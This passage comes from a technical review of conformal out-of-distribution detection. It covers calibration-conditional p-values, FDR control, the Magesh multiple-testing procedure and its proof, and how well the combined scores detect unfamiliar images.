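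*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) derives an upper limit on power from this. Suppose the batch contains five OOD inputs and a perfect detector scores all five as more anomalous than every calibration example. BH still needs five more p-values at the minimum, so at least five ordinary inputs must also score as more anomalous than every calibration example. The batch has about as many ordinary inputs as there are calibration examples, so the chance of this is about (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, and no detector can have more power than that with five OOD inputs. With ten, a perfect detector has a power of 100%.

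More calibration data raises the ceiling in jumps. With five OOD inputs, the ceiling is 33% at 1,998 calibration examples and 100% at 1,999. Between jumps it falls, for example from 3.1% at 1,000 examples to 2.4% at 1,100, because BH still needs ten flags and the ordinary inputs have more calibration scores to beat. A larger batch does not need more calibration data if the share of OOD inputs stays the same. If OOD inputs make up 1% of the batch and the target is 10%, they can supply enough flags by themselves only if n + 1 is at least 1/(0.10 × 0.01) = 1,000.

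### What a flag means

Under a 10% target, the chance that a particular flagged input is ordinary can differ from 10%. An input whose p-value is just below the threshold is usually more likely to be a false alarm than one whose score is more extreme than every calibration score.

Whether BH flags an input can also depend heavily on the rest of the batch. In a simulation with 2,500 calibration examples and a strong score, Hennhöfer and Preisach held one OOD input and its p-value fixed and changed the rest of the batch. BH flagged the input 74.5% of the time among 24 ordinary inputs, but only 44.7% of the time among 249. Replacing nine of the 249 with other OOD inputs raised the rate to 69.9%. Users of BH should therefore decide what counts as a batch before looking at the p-values.

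If a batch contains no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so the FDR equals the probability of raising at least one flag. A 10% target therefore allows false flags in one such batch in ten.

The actual rate can be much lower when the calibration set is small. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 ordinary inputs, BH would in practice need ten inputs more extreme than every calibration example to flag any of them, and the probability of that is about (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.1%. With 9,999 calibration examples, one such input is enough, and the probability of a flag is at least 9%.

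### Living with one calibration set

The guarantees so far are marginal, so they do not ensure that the false alarm rate is at most α for a particular calibration set. Once the set is chosen, the rule "flag if p ≤ α" has a fixed false alarm rate, which may be above or below α.

Bates and colleagues take the distribution of this number from earlier work. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α, rounded down. The rule flags every input that scores above the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so the false alarm rate is the share of the ordinary population above that point. If one replaces each calibration score by the share of the ordinary population that scores higher, the n results are independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them, which follows a Beta distribution:

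false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the false alarm rate varies across calibration sets as Beta(50, 950). Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten has a rate above 5.9%. With only 99 examples, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), and one set in ten exceeds 7.9%. With n calibration examples, the spread relative to α shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so a small α requires many examples. At α = 0.01, the rate can still exceed 1.5% with 1,600 examples.

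To protect the owner of an unlucky set, Bates and colleagues replace each p-value p by a larger one, p̃. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the new p-values satisfy

P(p̃ ≤ t | this calibration set) ≤ t for every t at once

The developers choose δ. A value of 0.1 means that the guarantee holds for at least nine calibration sets in ten. The method has three steps:

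1. Find numbers b_1 ≤ b_2 ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers is at most b_i for every i.
2. Compute the usual conformal p-value, which has the form i/(n + 1).
3. Replace it by b_i (a p-value of 1 stays at 1).

This works because the i-th smallest uniform number is the false alarm rate at the cut-off i/(n + 1), as in the Beta calculation, and b_i is an upper limit on that rate. The limits have to hold for all i simultaneously because BH's cut-off depends on the batch.

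There are several ways to choose the b_i. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, a choice based on a generalised Simes inequality raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A classical confidence band of constant width would be much worse for this purpose, since it adds 0.039 to every p-value. (The paper reports a smallest p-value above 0.1 for that band, but its formula gives 0.04.) For their experiments on real data, Bates and colleagues used a refinement that tunes the b_i by simulating uniform random numbers. It matches the Simes choice for very small p-values and is tighter for larger ones.

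Once the calibration set is fixed, the adjusted p-values of independent inputs are independent. Procedures that require independence, such as Fisher's test, can therefore use them without a special correction, and the result is valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. The same b_i also give an upper bound on the false alarm rate at every possible score cut-off, so an engineer who prefers raw scores can look at the whole curve before choosing a cut-off.

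### The price in power

Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-values on seven benchmark datasets, including card fraud, network intrusions and mammography. The score came from an isolation forest, which rates an example as unusual if a few random cuts can separate it from the rest of the data. They used half of the ordinary examples for training and calibration, with at most 2,000 for calibration. For each split of the data, they drew 100 test sets of up to 2,000 inputs, 10% of them outliers. They ran BH with Storey's correction, a target of 20% and δ = 0.1.

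They averaged the share of false discoveries over the 100 test sets to estimate the FDR that each calibration set's owner would experience. The table gives the average power and the 90th percentile of this FDR, a level that one owner in ten would exceed.

| Dataset | FDR, 90th percentile: usual p-values | FDR, 90th percentile: adjusted | Power: usual p-values | Power: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
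| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

Averaged over calibration sets, the usual p-values met the target on every dataset to within 0.2 percentage points. Results were worse with unlucky calibration sets, as the first column of figures shows. The adjustment fixed this almost completely, but the loss of power ranged from none on Shuttle to three quarters on Digits. On ALOI, the isolation forest found essentially no outliers with either method, so the adjustment had almost no power to reduce.

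Power was higher on several datasets when groups of inputs were tested instead of single inputs. In a second experiment, Bates and colleagues divided the test inputs into groups of ten, combined the p-values in each group with Fisher's test, and ran BH with Storey's correction over the groups at a 10% target. Power was 81.4% on Digits and 33.4% on Mammography with the adjusted p-values, and 96.8% and 59.9% with the usual ones. A flag identifies only a group, so someone still has to find the unusual inputs in it.

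Power fell much more in a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, which used 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs (50 of them OOD) and a 10% target. The Simes adjustment with δ = 0.1 reduced it from 55.7% to 0.1%. The resolution limit explains most of this drop. The smallest possible adjusted p-value was 0.0046, so BH had to flag at least 46 inputs or none, and the batch had only 50 OOD inputs. In the larger datasets of Bates and colleagues, with 2,000 calibration examples, 200 outliers and a 20% target, the minimum was about 23 flags.

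With 5,000 calibration examples, the gap in the simulation narrowed to 60.8% against 48.1%. But the adjusted p-values did protect against exceeding the 10% target. With 1,000 examples, they exceeded it for at most 2% of calibration sets, compared with 31% for the usual p-values.

So the adjustment makes sense for a team with thousands of calibration examples and a score that clearly separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Without both, the test may never flag an input, which would make its guarantee useless in practice.

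### Better data or a better score?

When BH flags too few inputs, the detector's AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, can be very misleading. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both had an AUROC of 0.9, with 1,000 calibration examples and 5% OOD inputs. One had a power of 49.5% and the other 0.02%.

AUROC weights every part of the ranking equally, but BH results depend only on the extreme end. If five inputs in a batch of 100 are OOD and the target false discovery rate is 10%, the p-value threshold for flagging five inputs is 0.005. The relevant measure is therefore tail recall, the share of OOD inputs that score above the 99.5th percentile of ordinary ones.

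They checked this on eight real datasets with three detectors each, using 2,000 calibration examples and batches of 2,000 inputs. Across the 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.92 with tail recall and only 0.43 with AUROC. An isolation forest on the Pendigits dataset had an AUROC of 0.970 and a power of 4.2%, while a different detector on the Satellite dataset had an AUROC of 0.867 and a power of 33.5%.

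With 1,000 calibration examples, the choice of detector mattered more than adding data. Doubling the calibration set to 2,000 examples changed power by a median of 0.2 percentage points, while switching detectors changed it by a median of 3.8. On the PageBlocks dataset, power ranged from 3.2% to 25.0% depending on the detector. With only 100 calibration examples, power could not exceed 2.6% for any score, so there was no point in improving the detector before adding calibration data.

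A team can calculate the ceiling in advance for any number of OOD inputs from the calibration set size, the batch size and the target level. Measuring tail recall is harder because it requires labelled OOD examples, and later OOD inputs may differ from them.

### Limits on the false share in the batch at hand

Even a calibration-conditional FDR is an average over batches. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of wrong flags in one batch, and it can be well above the FDR. The FDR guarantee also requires the analyst to fix α beforehand. An analyst who sees three flags at 5% and then tries 10% loses the guarantee.

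*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems. It computes an upper bound on the FDP that holds for all p-value cut-offs t simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst can try as many cut-offs as she likes.

Their method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of the p-values in an all-ordinary batch depends only on n and m. Neither the data nor the score affects it, because only the ranks matter, so a computer can simulate it:

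1. Draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores and the rest as test scores, and compute the m p-values. (Song and colleagues replace the "+1" in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes each p-value exactly uniform.)
2. Let F(t) be the share of these p-values at or below t. Record the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99.
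3. Repeat this many times and find the value T that a share 1 − δ of the runs do not exceed. With 99 runs and δ = 0.1, T is the 90th smallest result.
4. Set G(t) = t + T·√(t(1 − t)), but no higher than 1. Below t = 0.01, use G(0.01), and above t = 0.99, use 1.

The limit for the real batch is then

FDP(t) ≤ m·G(t) / (number of inputs with p ≤ t)

The numerator is an upper limit on how many p-values would be t or less if all m inputs were ordinary. A real batch has at most m ordinary inputs, so the limit also holds for the ordinary inputs in it. Suppose m = 1,000 and G(0.01) = 0.025. Then at most 1,000 × 0.025 = 25 ordinary inputs have p-values of 0.01 or less. If 100 inputs in the batch have p-values that low and are flagged, at most 25% of the flags are wrong.

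Two refinements tighten this limit. If a slightly higher cut-off adds only three flags to those 100, it can add at most three false ones, so the limit there is 28 even if the formula gives more. And if there are too few large p-values for all 1,000 inputs to be ordinary, a smaller number can replace m.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) gave an earlier limit of this kind, the straight line G(t) = t + λ. This line is loose for small t, where people usually put the cut-off. The square root in the newer formula keeps G(t) close to the simulated curves there.

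Song and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, where 10% of the test inputs were outliers. With a 90% guarantee, the limit stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 96 of 100 runs. They also tested it on a related task, picking drug candidates that bind strongly to a target from a dataset of 30,060 drug-target pairs. There the limit stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs.

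In the drug task, they also simulated an analyst who started BH at a level of 5% and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The level at which she stopped was below the true share of wrong selections, while the simultaneous limit stayed above that share. The limit is conservative at any single cut-off, including the one BH would choose, because it must hold at every cut-off at once.

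## Testing one input with many scores: the Magesh procedure and its guarantee

The Magesh procedure computes many scores for one input and uses them to decide whether to flag it, whereas the Bates procedure applies one score to many inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) first described the procedure, and the 2023 journal version added a simpler variant with Bonferroni thresholds. The procedure works with any trained model and any set of scores, and it needs no OOD examples. Its guarantee limits the false alarm probability for the calibration set actually in use, whereas the Haroush test has only a marginal guarantee, which averages over possible calibration sets.

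Developers also run several detectors side by side without any joint guarantee. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three anomaly detectors, each with a conformal threshold that limits its false alarm rate to 5%. The strictest filter passes an input only if all three detectors pass it. The three limits imply only that the filter's false alarm rate is at most 15%, which it would reach if each detector were at its limit and no two raised a false alarm on the same input.

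### A definition that includes the model

So far, an OOD input has meant one that does not come from the reference distribution. Magesh and colleagues regard this as the definition of an outlier. They think an OOD detector should warn that a particular model's output is untrustworthy, so OOD should be defined in terms of the model. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a similar alternative, in which the detector looks for inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise.

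Let X be an input, Y its correct label and Ŷ the model's prediction. Let P(X, Ŷ) be the joint distribution of inputs and predictions when the inputs come from the reference distribution. The null hypothesis is that the new input and its correct label follow this distribution:

(X_new, Y_new) ~ P(X, Ŷ)

This can fail either because the input is strange or because the input is ordinary but the model does not predict its correct label.

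Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because the null hypothesis holds only if the model makes no errors. If a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images, one in twenty correct labels differs from the prediction. New ordinary images with their correct labels therefore do not follow P(X, Ŷ), and the null hypothesis is false even for the data the model was built for.

Magesh and colleagues also use the definition to argue that a detector needs other quantities from the model besides its final output, such as the features in intermediate layers. The correct label of a new input and the exact distribution P(X, Ŷ) are both unknown. The obvious substitutes are the model's prediction for the label and the training data for the distribution. But a well-trained network predicts nearly all its training labels correctly, so the training pairs (X, Ŷ) are almost the same as the pairs (X,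 Y), which don't depend on the model. The test then only checks whether the new pair resembles the training data.

That conclusion is reasonable, but scores from inner layers don't restore the information lost by replacing Y with Ŷ. An ordinary input paired with the model's own prediction follows P(X, Ŷ) by construction, whether or not the prediction is right, so the test can't detect the second kind of failure. Inner-layer scores can't reveal the correct label, because for a trained model they depend only on the input. They may happen to be unusual for images that the network misclassifies, but the test doesn't check whether they are.

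The procedure checks whether each score looks normal compared with its values on the calibration set. If that set is a random sample of ordinary inputs, it includes some that the model gets wrong, and the limit on false alarms covers such inputs too. In effect, the procedure uses the model's scores to test the older null hypothesis, that the input comes from the reference distribution. A flag is also evidence against the stricter hypothesis, but the model may still be wrong about an input that passes.

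The procedure would come closer to the definition if the calibration set held only inputs that the model handles correctly, because the null hypothesis would then be about those inputs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this for language models by calibrating only on prompts that do not lead to hallucinations.

A further objection is that no function of an input can contain more information about it than the input itself. Magesh and colleagues reply that internal scores add information about the model, which is part of their definition of OOD. Internal scores are also practical, because nobody can directly test the joint distribution of thousands of pixel values, and a network condenses those values into far fewer features. But the network condenses them for its own task, so a trained classifier may have discarded information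 that would expose an OOD input, as Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. They train a network for detection instead.

### Why not add the scores up?

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them. Suppose two scores are independent and standard normal for ordinary inputs. For some kind of OOD input, the first score shifts up by 3 and the second down by 3, so the input looks very unusual by the first score and exceptionally typical by the second.

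The two shifts cancel in the sum, so it has mean 0 and variance 2 for both ordinary and OOD inputs. A test of the sum with a false alarm rate of 10% therefore detects 10% of the OOD inputs, the same as flagging 10% of inputs at random.

We can instead test the scores separately, using BH at the same level. The detector then flags the input if the smaller p-value is at most 0.05 or if both are at most 0.10. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a score of 1.645. The first score averages 3 for these OOD inputs, so it exceeds 1.645 with probability 91%, and the detector's power is at least 91%.

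Magesh and colleagues use the same example with shifts of 1 and −1. The sum again detects 10%, while separate tests detect at least 26%. They also note that the sum can detect more than separate tests. If both scores shift up by 1, the sum detects 55% and the separate tests 47%, because adding the scores combines two weak signals.

The argument for testing K scores separately is that the power is at least that of the best single score tested at level α/K, regardless of the other scores. Summing the scores guarantees no such minimum. Since nobody knows in advance how OOD inputs will affect the scores, Magesh and colleagues prefer this guarantee to the chance of higher power. The lower bound falls as K grows, however, and the corrections that their test needs reduce it further.

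### The test

The developers choose K scores, a level α and a margin ε greater than zero. They compute all K scores for each of the n calibration inputs. For a new input, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the K scores.
2. Turn each one into a conformal p-value by comparing it with the same score on the calibration inputs.
3. Sort the p-values, and compare the i-th smallest with the threshold t_i = α·i / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
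4. Flag the input if at least one p-value is at or below its threshold.

These are the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds divided by 1 + ε. The harmonic sum allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

In their experiments with the ResNet-34 network, Magesh and colleagues combined eleven scores: five Mahalanobis distances and five Gram deviations from different layers, plus the energy score. For K = 11, the harmonic sum is about 3.02. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first threshold is

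0.1 / (2 × 3.02 × 11) = 0.0015

and the others are multiples of it, up to 0.0166 for the largest p-value. A single score can trigger a flag only if it is among the most extreme 0.15% or so. The calibration set must contain at least 664 inputs for a p-value that small to be possible.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction limits the false discovery rate. For an ordinary input, every rejection is false, so this rate equals the false alarm probability.

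### Why positive dependence does not help here

The Bates procedure can use BH without the harmonic sum because its p-values are linked only by a shared calibration set, which makes them positively dependent (PRDS). In the Magesh procedure, the p-values also come from the same input, so their dependence is also affected by how the scores relate to each other, which can take any form. For example, if one score is the negative of another, a small p-value for the first means a large one for the second.

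Magesh and colleagues write that PRDS does not hold in their setting, but it is more precise to say that it is not guaranteed to hold. Eleven copies of the same score, for example, would satisfy it. PRDS has been proved for separate inputs, but there is no such proof for an arbitrary set of network scores, and Bates and colleagues remark that PRDS is usually hard to verify in practice.

A small example shows that the harmonic sum can be necessary. Take two scores and BH at level 0.10, which flags an ordinary input if the smaller p-value is at most 0.05 or both are at most 0.10. Suppose that the p-values depend on each other as follows:

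- with probability 5%, the first is below 0.05 and the second is above 0.10;
- with probability 5%, the second is below 0.05 and the first is above 0.10;
- with probability 5%, both lie between 0.05 and 0.10;
- otherwise, both are above 0.10.

Each p-value is valid on its own, since it falls below 0.05 with probability 5% and below 0.10 with probability 10%. But BH flags the input in the first three cases, so the false alarm probability is 15%. That is the nominal level times 1.5, the harmonic sum for K = 2.

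Without the margin, the Magesh test is a rule that Hommel published in 1983. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020) explain in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that, for every K, some form of dependence makes this rule's false alarm probability exactly α. No constant smaller than the harmonic sum would keep that probability at or below α under every form of dependence.

Real scores are unlikely to be arranged this way. Detection scores for the same image often rise together, and *Combine and Conquer* (2024), which combines 14 of them, adds a separate correction for their correlation. The harmonic sum makes the test more conservative so that developers don't have to check how the scores depend on each other. If they knew enough about the dependence, they could drop it. According to *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024), the uncorrected Simes test is valid for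 scores that follow a joint normal distribution with no negative correlations. However, there is no particular reason to expect the Gram deviation, a sum of excesses over recorded ranges, to be normally distributed.

### The proof

The theorem states that if the calibration set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set,

P(flag an ordinary input | this calibration set) ≤ α

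Magesh and colleagues adapt Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 proof. The main change is that the p-values are conformal, so each has its own actual false alarm rate at each threshold. Let r(i, j) be the probability that the i-th score of an ordinary input gets a p-value of at most t_j, given the calibration set. Ideally this would equal t_j, but with an unlucky calibration set it is larger.

**Split by the number of rejections.** Let A_m be the event that the test rejects exactly m of the K hypotheses. These events exclude each other, so the false alarm probability is P(A_1) + … + P(A_K). When A_m happens, exactly m of the p-values are at or below t_m. Adding up P(A_m and p_i ≤ t_m) over all K scores therefore counts A_m exactly m times, and

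P(A_m) = (1/m) · sum over i of P(A_m and p_i ≤ t_m)

**Bound the sum.** Cut the range from 0 to t_m into steps, where step j runs from t_(j−1) to t_j and t_0 = 0. If p_i lies in step j and counts towards A_m, then m is at least j, so the weight 1/m is at most 1/j. Replace it by 1/j. The weight no longer depends on m, and since the events A_m exclude each other, their probabilities within a step add up to at most the probability of the step. This gives

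false alarm probability ≤ sum over i and j of (1/j) · P(p_i lies in step j)

Nothing has been assumed about how the scores depend on each other. The right-hand side involves each p-value separately.

The probability of step j is r(i, j) − r(i, j−1). Collecting the terms that contain each r(i, j) turns the bound for score i into

r(i,1)/(1·2) + r(i,2)/(2·3) + … + r(i,K−1)/((K−1)·K) + r(i,K)/K

**Use the margin.** Suppose every r(i, j) is at most (1 + ε)·t_j. Since t_j is proportional to j, the factor j cancels in each term, and the bound for one score becomes

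((1 + ε)·α / (C·K)) · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K + 1)

The bracket is the harmonic sum. C was chosen to cancel both this sum and 1 + ε, which leaves α/K per score, or α for all K scores.

**Insert the Beta law.** It remains to show that the r(i, j) are rarely too large. For a single score, this is the same question that Bates and colleagues faced. Let a_j be (n + 1)·t_j, rounded down. Across calibration sets,

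r(i, j) ~ Beta(a_j, n + 1 − a_j)

with a mean of a_j/(n + 1), which is at most t_j. The margin leaves room for r(i, j) to exceed this mean by a factor of 1 + ε.

**A union bound covers all K² pairs of a score and a threshold.** If each r(i, j) exceeds (1 + ε)·t_j with probability at most δ/K², then the probability that at least one of them does is at most δ. This step also works under any dependence among the r(i, j), which matters because they all come from the same calibration inputs.

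The Beta law assumes that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the reference distribution and that the developers fixed the scores without using those inputs. Magesh and colleagues partly met these assumptions by computing class means, covariances and Gram ranges from 45,000 training images separate from the 5,000 calibration images.

The guarantee holds as long as the calibration set and the reference distribution stay the same. With a good calibration set, each new ordinary input has a false alarm probability of at most α. At α = 0.1, a detector that receives 1,000 ordinary inputs a day may still raise 100 false alarms in that time.

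### How large must the calibration set be?

Magesh and colleagues require n to be large enough that, for every threshold j, a Beta(a_j, n + 1 − a_j) variable stays below (1 + ε)·a_j/(n + 1) with probability at least 1 − δ/K². They give no closed formula for n, but they plot the required sizes for K = 5 and ε = 1, a value of ε that they call conservative.

Their main experiments used up to eleven scores, a false alarm level of 0.1 and 5,000 calibration images. The figures below are a new calculation from their condition for K = 11, not results from their paper.

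They are easy to check because the probability that a Beta(a, n + 1 − a) variable exceeds x equals the probability that n independent trials, each with success probability x, give fewer than a successes. The first threshold is the hardest because it has the smallest a_j and so the largest relative spread.

At ε = 1, (n + 1)·t_1 is 7.53, so a_1 = 7. We then need the probability that 5,000 trials, each with success probability 14/5,001, give at most 6 successes. The expected number is about 14.

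| ε | First threshold | a_1 | Chance that the rate is too high | Chance × 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00151 | 7 | 0.01415 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.00100 | 5 | 0.00085 | 0.103 |

The last column is the smallest δ that the condition allows. At ε = 1 it is above 1, so no possible δ satisfies the condition and 5,000 images are too few. At ε = 2 the condition holds with δ = 0.103, so the guarantee holds for at least 89.7% of calibration sets. Reaching δ = 0.1 at ε = 1 would take about 10,600 calibration images.

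But the condition is stricter than the proof requires. It applies the worst probability, from the first threshold, to all 121 pairs, although only eleven of them involve that threshold and the probabilities fall quickly for the others. It also rounds the limit on r(i, j) down from 15.05/5,001 to 14/5,001. Adding up the 121 actual probabilities gives a δ of about 0.090 at ε = 1 and 0.009 at ε = 2. So with 5,000 images, the theorem's conclusion holds at ε = 1 for at least about 91% of calibration sets, even though the published condition fails.

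The margin makes the test conservative on average. The mean of r(i, j) is at most t_j, so the same proof without the factor 1 + ε shows that the false alarm probability, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α/(1 + ε). For ε = 1 and α = 0.1, this bound is 5%.

Magesh and colleagues measured false alarm rates for ResNet-34 and DenseNet with either CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the in-distribution data. The rate stayed within the theoretical limit in all four cases. It was well below the limit for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and close to it for ResNet-34 on SVHN.

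The second result is a little suspicious. With a margin of 1, the rate should typically be no more than half the limit, even under the worst dependence. A rate close to the limit suggests either that ε was small or that new images scored higher than the calibration images. The latter is plausible because the calibration images came from the datasets' training images, and the pre-trained networks may already have been fitted to them. In that case, the theorem would not apply.

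### Bonferroni is hard to beat

The journal version also gives a Bonferroni variant of the test. It flags the input if any p-value is at most

α / ((1 + ε)·K)

The proof is shorter because there is only one threshold. The union bound limits the false alarm probability to the sum of K rates instead of K², and no harmonic sum is needed. Each rate follows a Beta distribution.

With K = 11 and the same ε, the j-th threshold of the BH-style test is j/3.02 times the Bonferroni threshold, so it is lower for the three smallest p-values and higher from the fourth on. The BH-style test can therefore flag an input that Bonferroni misses only if at least four scores are extreme. If only one to three are extreme, Bonferroni may flag an input that the BH-style test misses.

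The same margin, however, gives the Bonferroni variant a stronger guarantee than the BH-style test. For α = 0.1, 5,000 calibration inputs and ε = 1, the δ calculated from the published conditions is about 0.001 for the Bonferroni variant, compared with 0.09 for the BH-style test even after the more careful sum. The Bonferroni threshold is larger, so its actual false alarm rate varies less in relative terms and a smaller margin is enough. At ε = 0.5, its calculated δ is about 0.08.

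| Rank of p-value | BH-style, ε = 1 (δ ≈ 0.09) | Bonferroni, ε = 1 (δ ≈ 0.001) | Bonferroni, ε = 0.5 (δ ≈ 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |
| 11 | 0.0166 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 |

The tests in the second and fourth columns have guarantees of about the same strength. In that comparison, the BH-style test does better only when at least five scores are extreme together.

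Which test is better depends on how OOD inputs affect the scores. If the scores are normally distributed and an OOD input shifts just one of the eleven by 3, that score alone triggers the BH-style test 51% of the time and Bonferroni, at ε = 0.5, 69% of the time. If all eleven scores always agree and shift together by 3, the BH-style test can use its last and highest threshold, so it detects 81% of OOD inputs, while Bonferroni still detects 69%.

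Magesh and colleagues report that their BH-style test generally detected more than the Bonferroni variant. Scores from successive layers probably tend to be extreme together, which would favour the BH-style test. But the paper compares the tests at the same false alarm probability, 10%, where the harmonic sum and the margins no longer matter. The comparison therefore shows that rising thresholds suit these scores better than a flat one, but not which test detects more when both use the thresholds required for the guarantee.

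### More power from the same calibration data

Vovk and colleagues found a rule that is strictly better than Hommel's for four or more p-values and still valid under any dependence. The rule adds up contributions from the p-values, whereas Hommel's requires enough p-values below a single threshold. A p-value between t_(j−1) and t_j contributes 1/j, and one above the last threshold contributes nothing. The rule rejects when the contributions total at least 1.

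With K = 11, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, suppose an input has p-values of 0.0050, 0.0052, 0.0055, 0.0110 and 0.0115, and the other six are large. The first three lie in step 4 and the next two in step 8, so the total is

3 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 = 1

and the new rule flags the input. The Magesh test does not, because each of the five p-values is above the threshold for its rank. Nor does Bonferroni with the same margin.

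The new rule flags everything the Magesh test flags. If m p-values are at or below t_m, each contributes at least 1/m, so the total is at least 1.

The calibration-conditional guarantee also carries over, although neither paper mentions this. For an ordinary input, the average total is the sum over i and j of (1/j)·P(p_i lies in step j). This is the bound in the second step of the Magesh proof, and the rest of that proof shows that it is at most α for a good calibration set. Since the total is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 1 with probability at most α. The same n, ε and δ therefore work for both rules, so developers can switch to the better one without changing them.

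Such improvements are limited, because Vovk and colleagues proved that no rule that treats all the p-values alike and is valid under any dependence can give a smaller combined p-value than the uncorrected Simes test. For eleven scores, such a rule can recover at most the factor of 3.02.

Reehorst and Schniter avoid the factor by calibrating the combined score. They use any fixed rule to merge the individual scores into one number, then compute a conformal p-value for that number from a separate validation set. A single p-value needs no correction, so the Beta law gives the cut-off directly. They search for the largest cut-off that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

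For 5,000 validation inputs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this cut-off is about 0.095, so the guarantee lowers it about 5% below the nominal level. In the Magesh test at ε = 1, the margin alone halves the nominal level, and the harmonic sum usually reduces it further.

The method needs two separate sets of data, because the inputs that calibrate the combined number must not be used to design it. Reehorst and Schniter use the training data to put the individual scores on a common scale. This is safe because, as in the Haroush test, only the final ranking has to be fair.

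Ranking the combined score also adapts to the scores' actual dependence, while the Magesh thresholds are set for the worst case. For a single yes-or-no decision with thousands of calibration inputs, ranking seems better. A practical advantage of the Magesh test is that a developer can add or remove a score by recomputing the thresholds, without calibrating a new combined statistic.

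## How well combined scores detect unfamiliar images

The Magesh procedure limits false alarms but does not guarantee any level of detection, so its power has to be measured experimentally. Magesh and colleagues tested it on small photographs in 2022 and 2023. Later papers combined evidence from more networks or with other rules, and one of them used full-size images.

Several of these papers treat in-distribution images as the positives and report the share of OOD images that a detector misses. The figures below are converted to the share it detects.

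### Eleven scores on small photographs

Magesh and colleagues used two pre-trained networks, ResNet34 and DenseNet, with either CIFAR-10 or SVHN (images of house numbers) as the in-distribution data. The four sets of OOD images were photographs from LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN, and whichever of CIFAR-10 and SVHN was not the in-distribution data. The combined test used 5,000 calibration images. It combined eleven scores on ResNet34 and nine on DenseNet, where it used four layers instead of five.

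The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates over the four OOD sets when CIFAR-10 is in-distribution and the false alarm probability is 10%.

| Method | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Mahalanobis score, one late layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram deviation, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Vote among all scores | 81.1–91.3% | 81.0–83.8% |
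| Mahalanobis scores of all layers, BH-style test | 87.9–98.1% | 93.2–96.4% |
| All scores, Bonferroni | 95.9–97.0% | 91.1–96.5% |
| All scores, BH-style test | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

(The vote flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their own cut-offs.)

The main benefit of combining all the scores is that the lowest detection rate stays high. On DenseNet, the energy score detected 96.9% of LSUN images but only 42.4% of images of house numbers, and someone choosing a score in advance wouldn't know which kind of image to expect. The full combination was the best method in only three of the eight CIFAR-10 cases, but it was never more than one percentage point behind the best.

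On ResNet34, the Mahalanobis scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 often rejected LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN images but rarely rejected images of house numbers. The two scores from layer 4 were more useful for house numbers than for the other three sets.

Much of the improvement comes from using more layers rather than from mixing kinds of score. For ImageNet pictures on ResNet34, one late layer's Mahalanobis score detected 85.5%, the five layers' scores together detected 96.9%, and all eleven scores detected 97.0%. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, the full combination detected 95.2% to 100%, but the Mahalanobis scores alone did as well or better in all eight cases. Mixing kinds of score helped when SVHN's house numbers were the OOD images. On ResNet34, the five Mahalanobis scores detected 87.9% of them, and the full set detected 97.1%.

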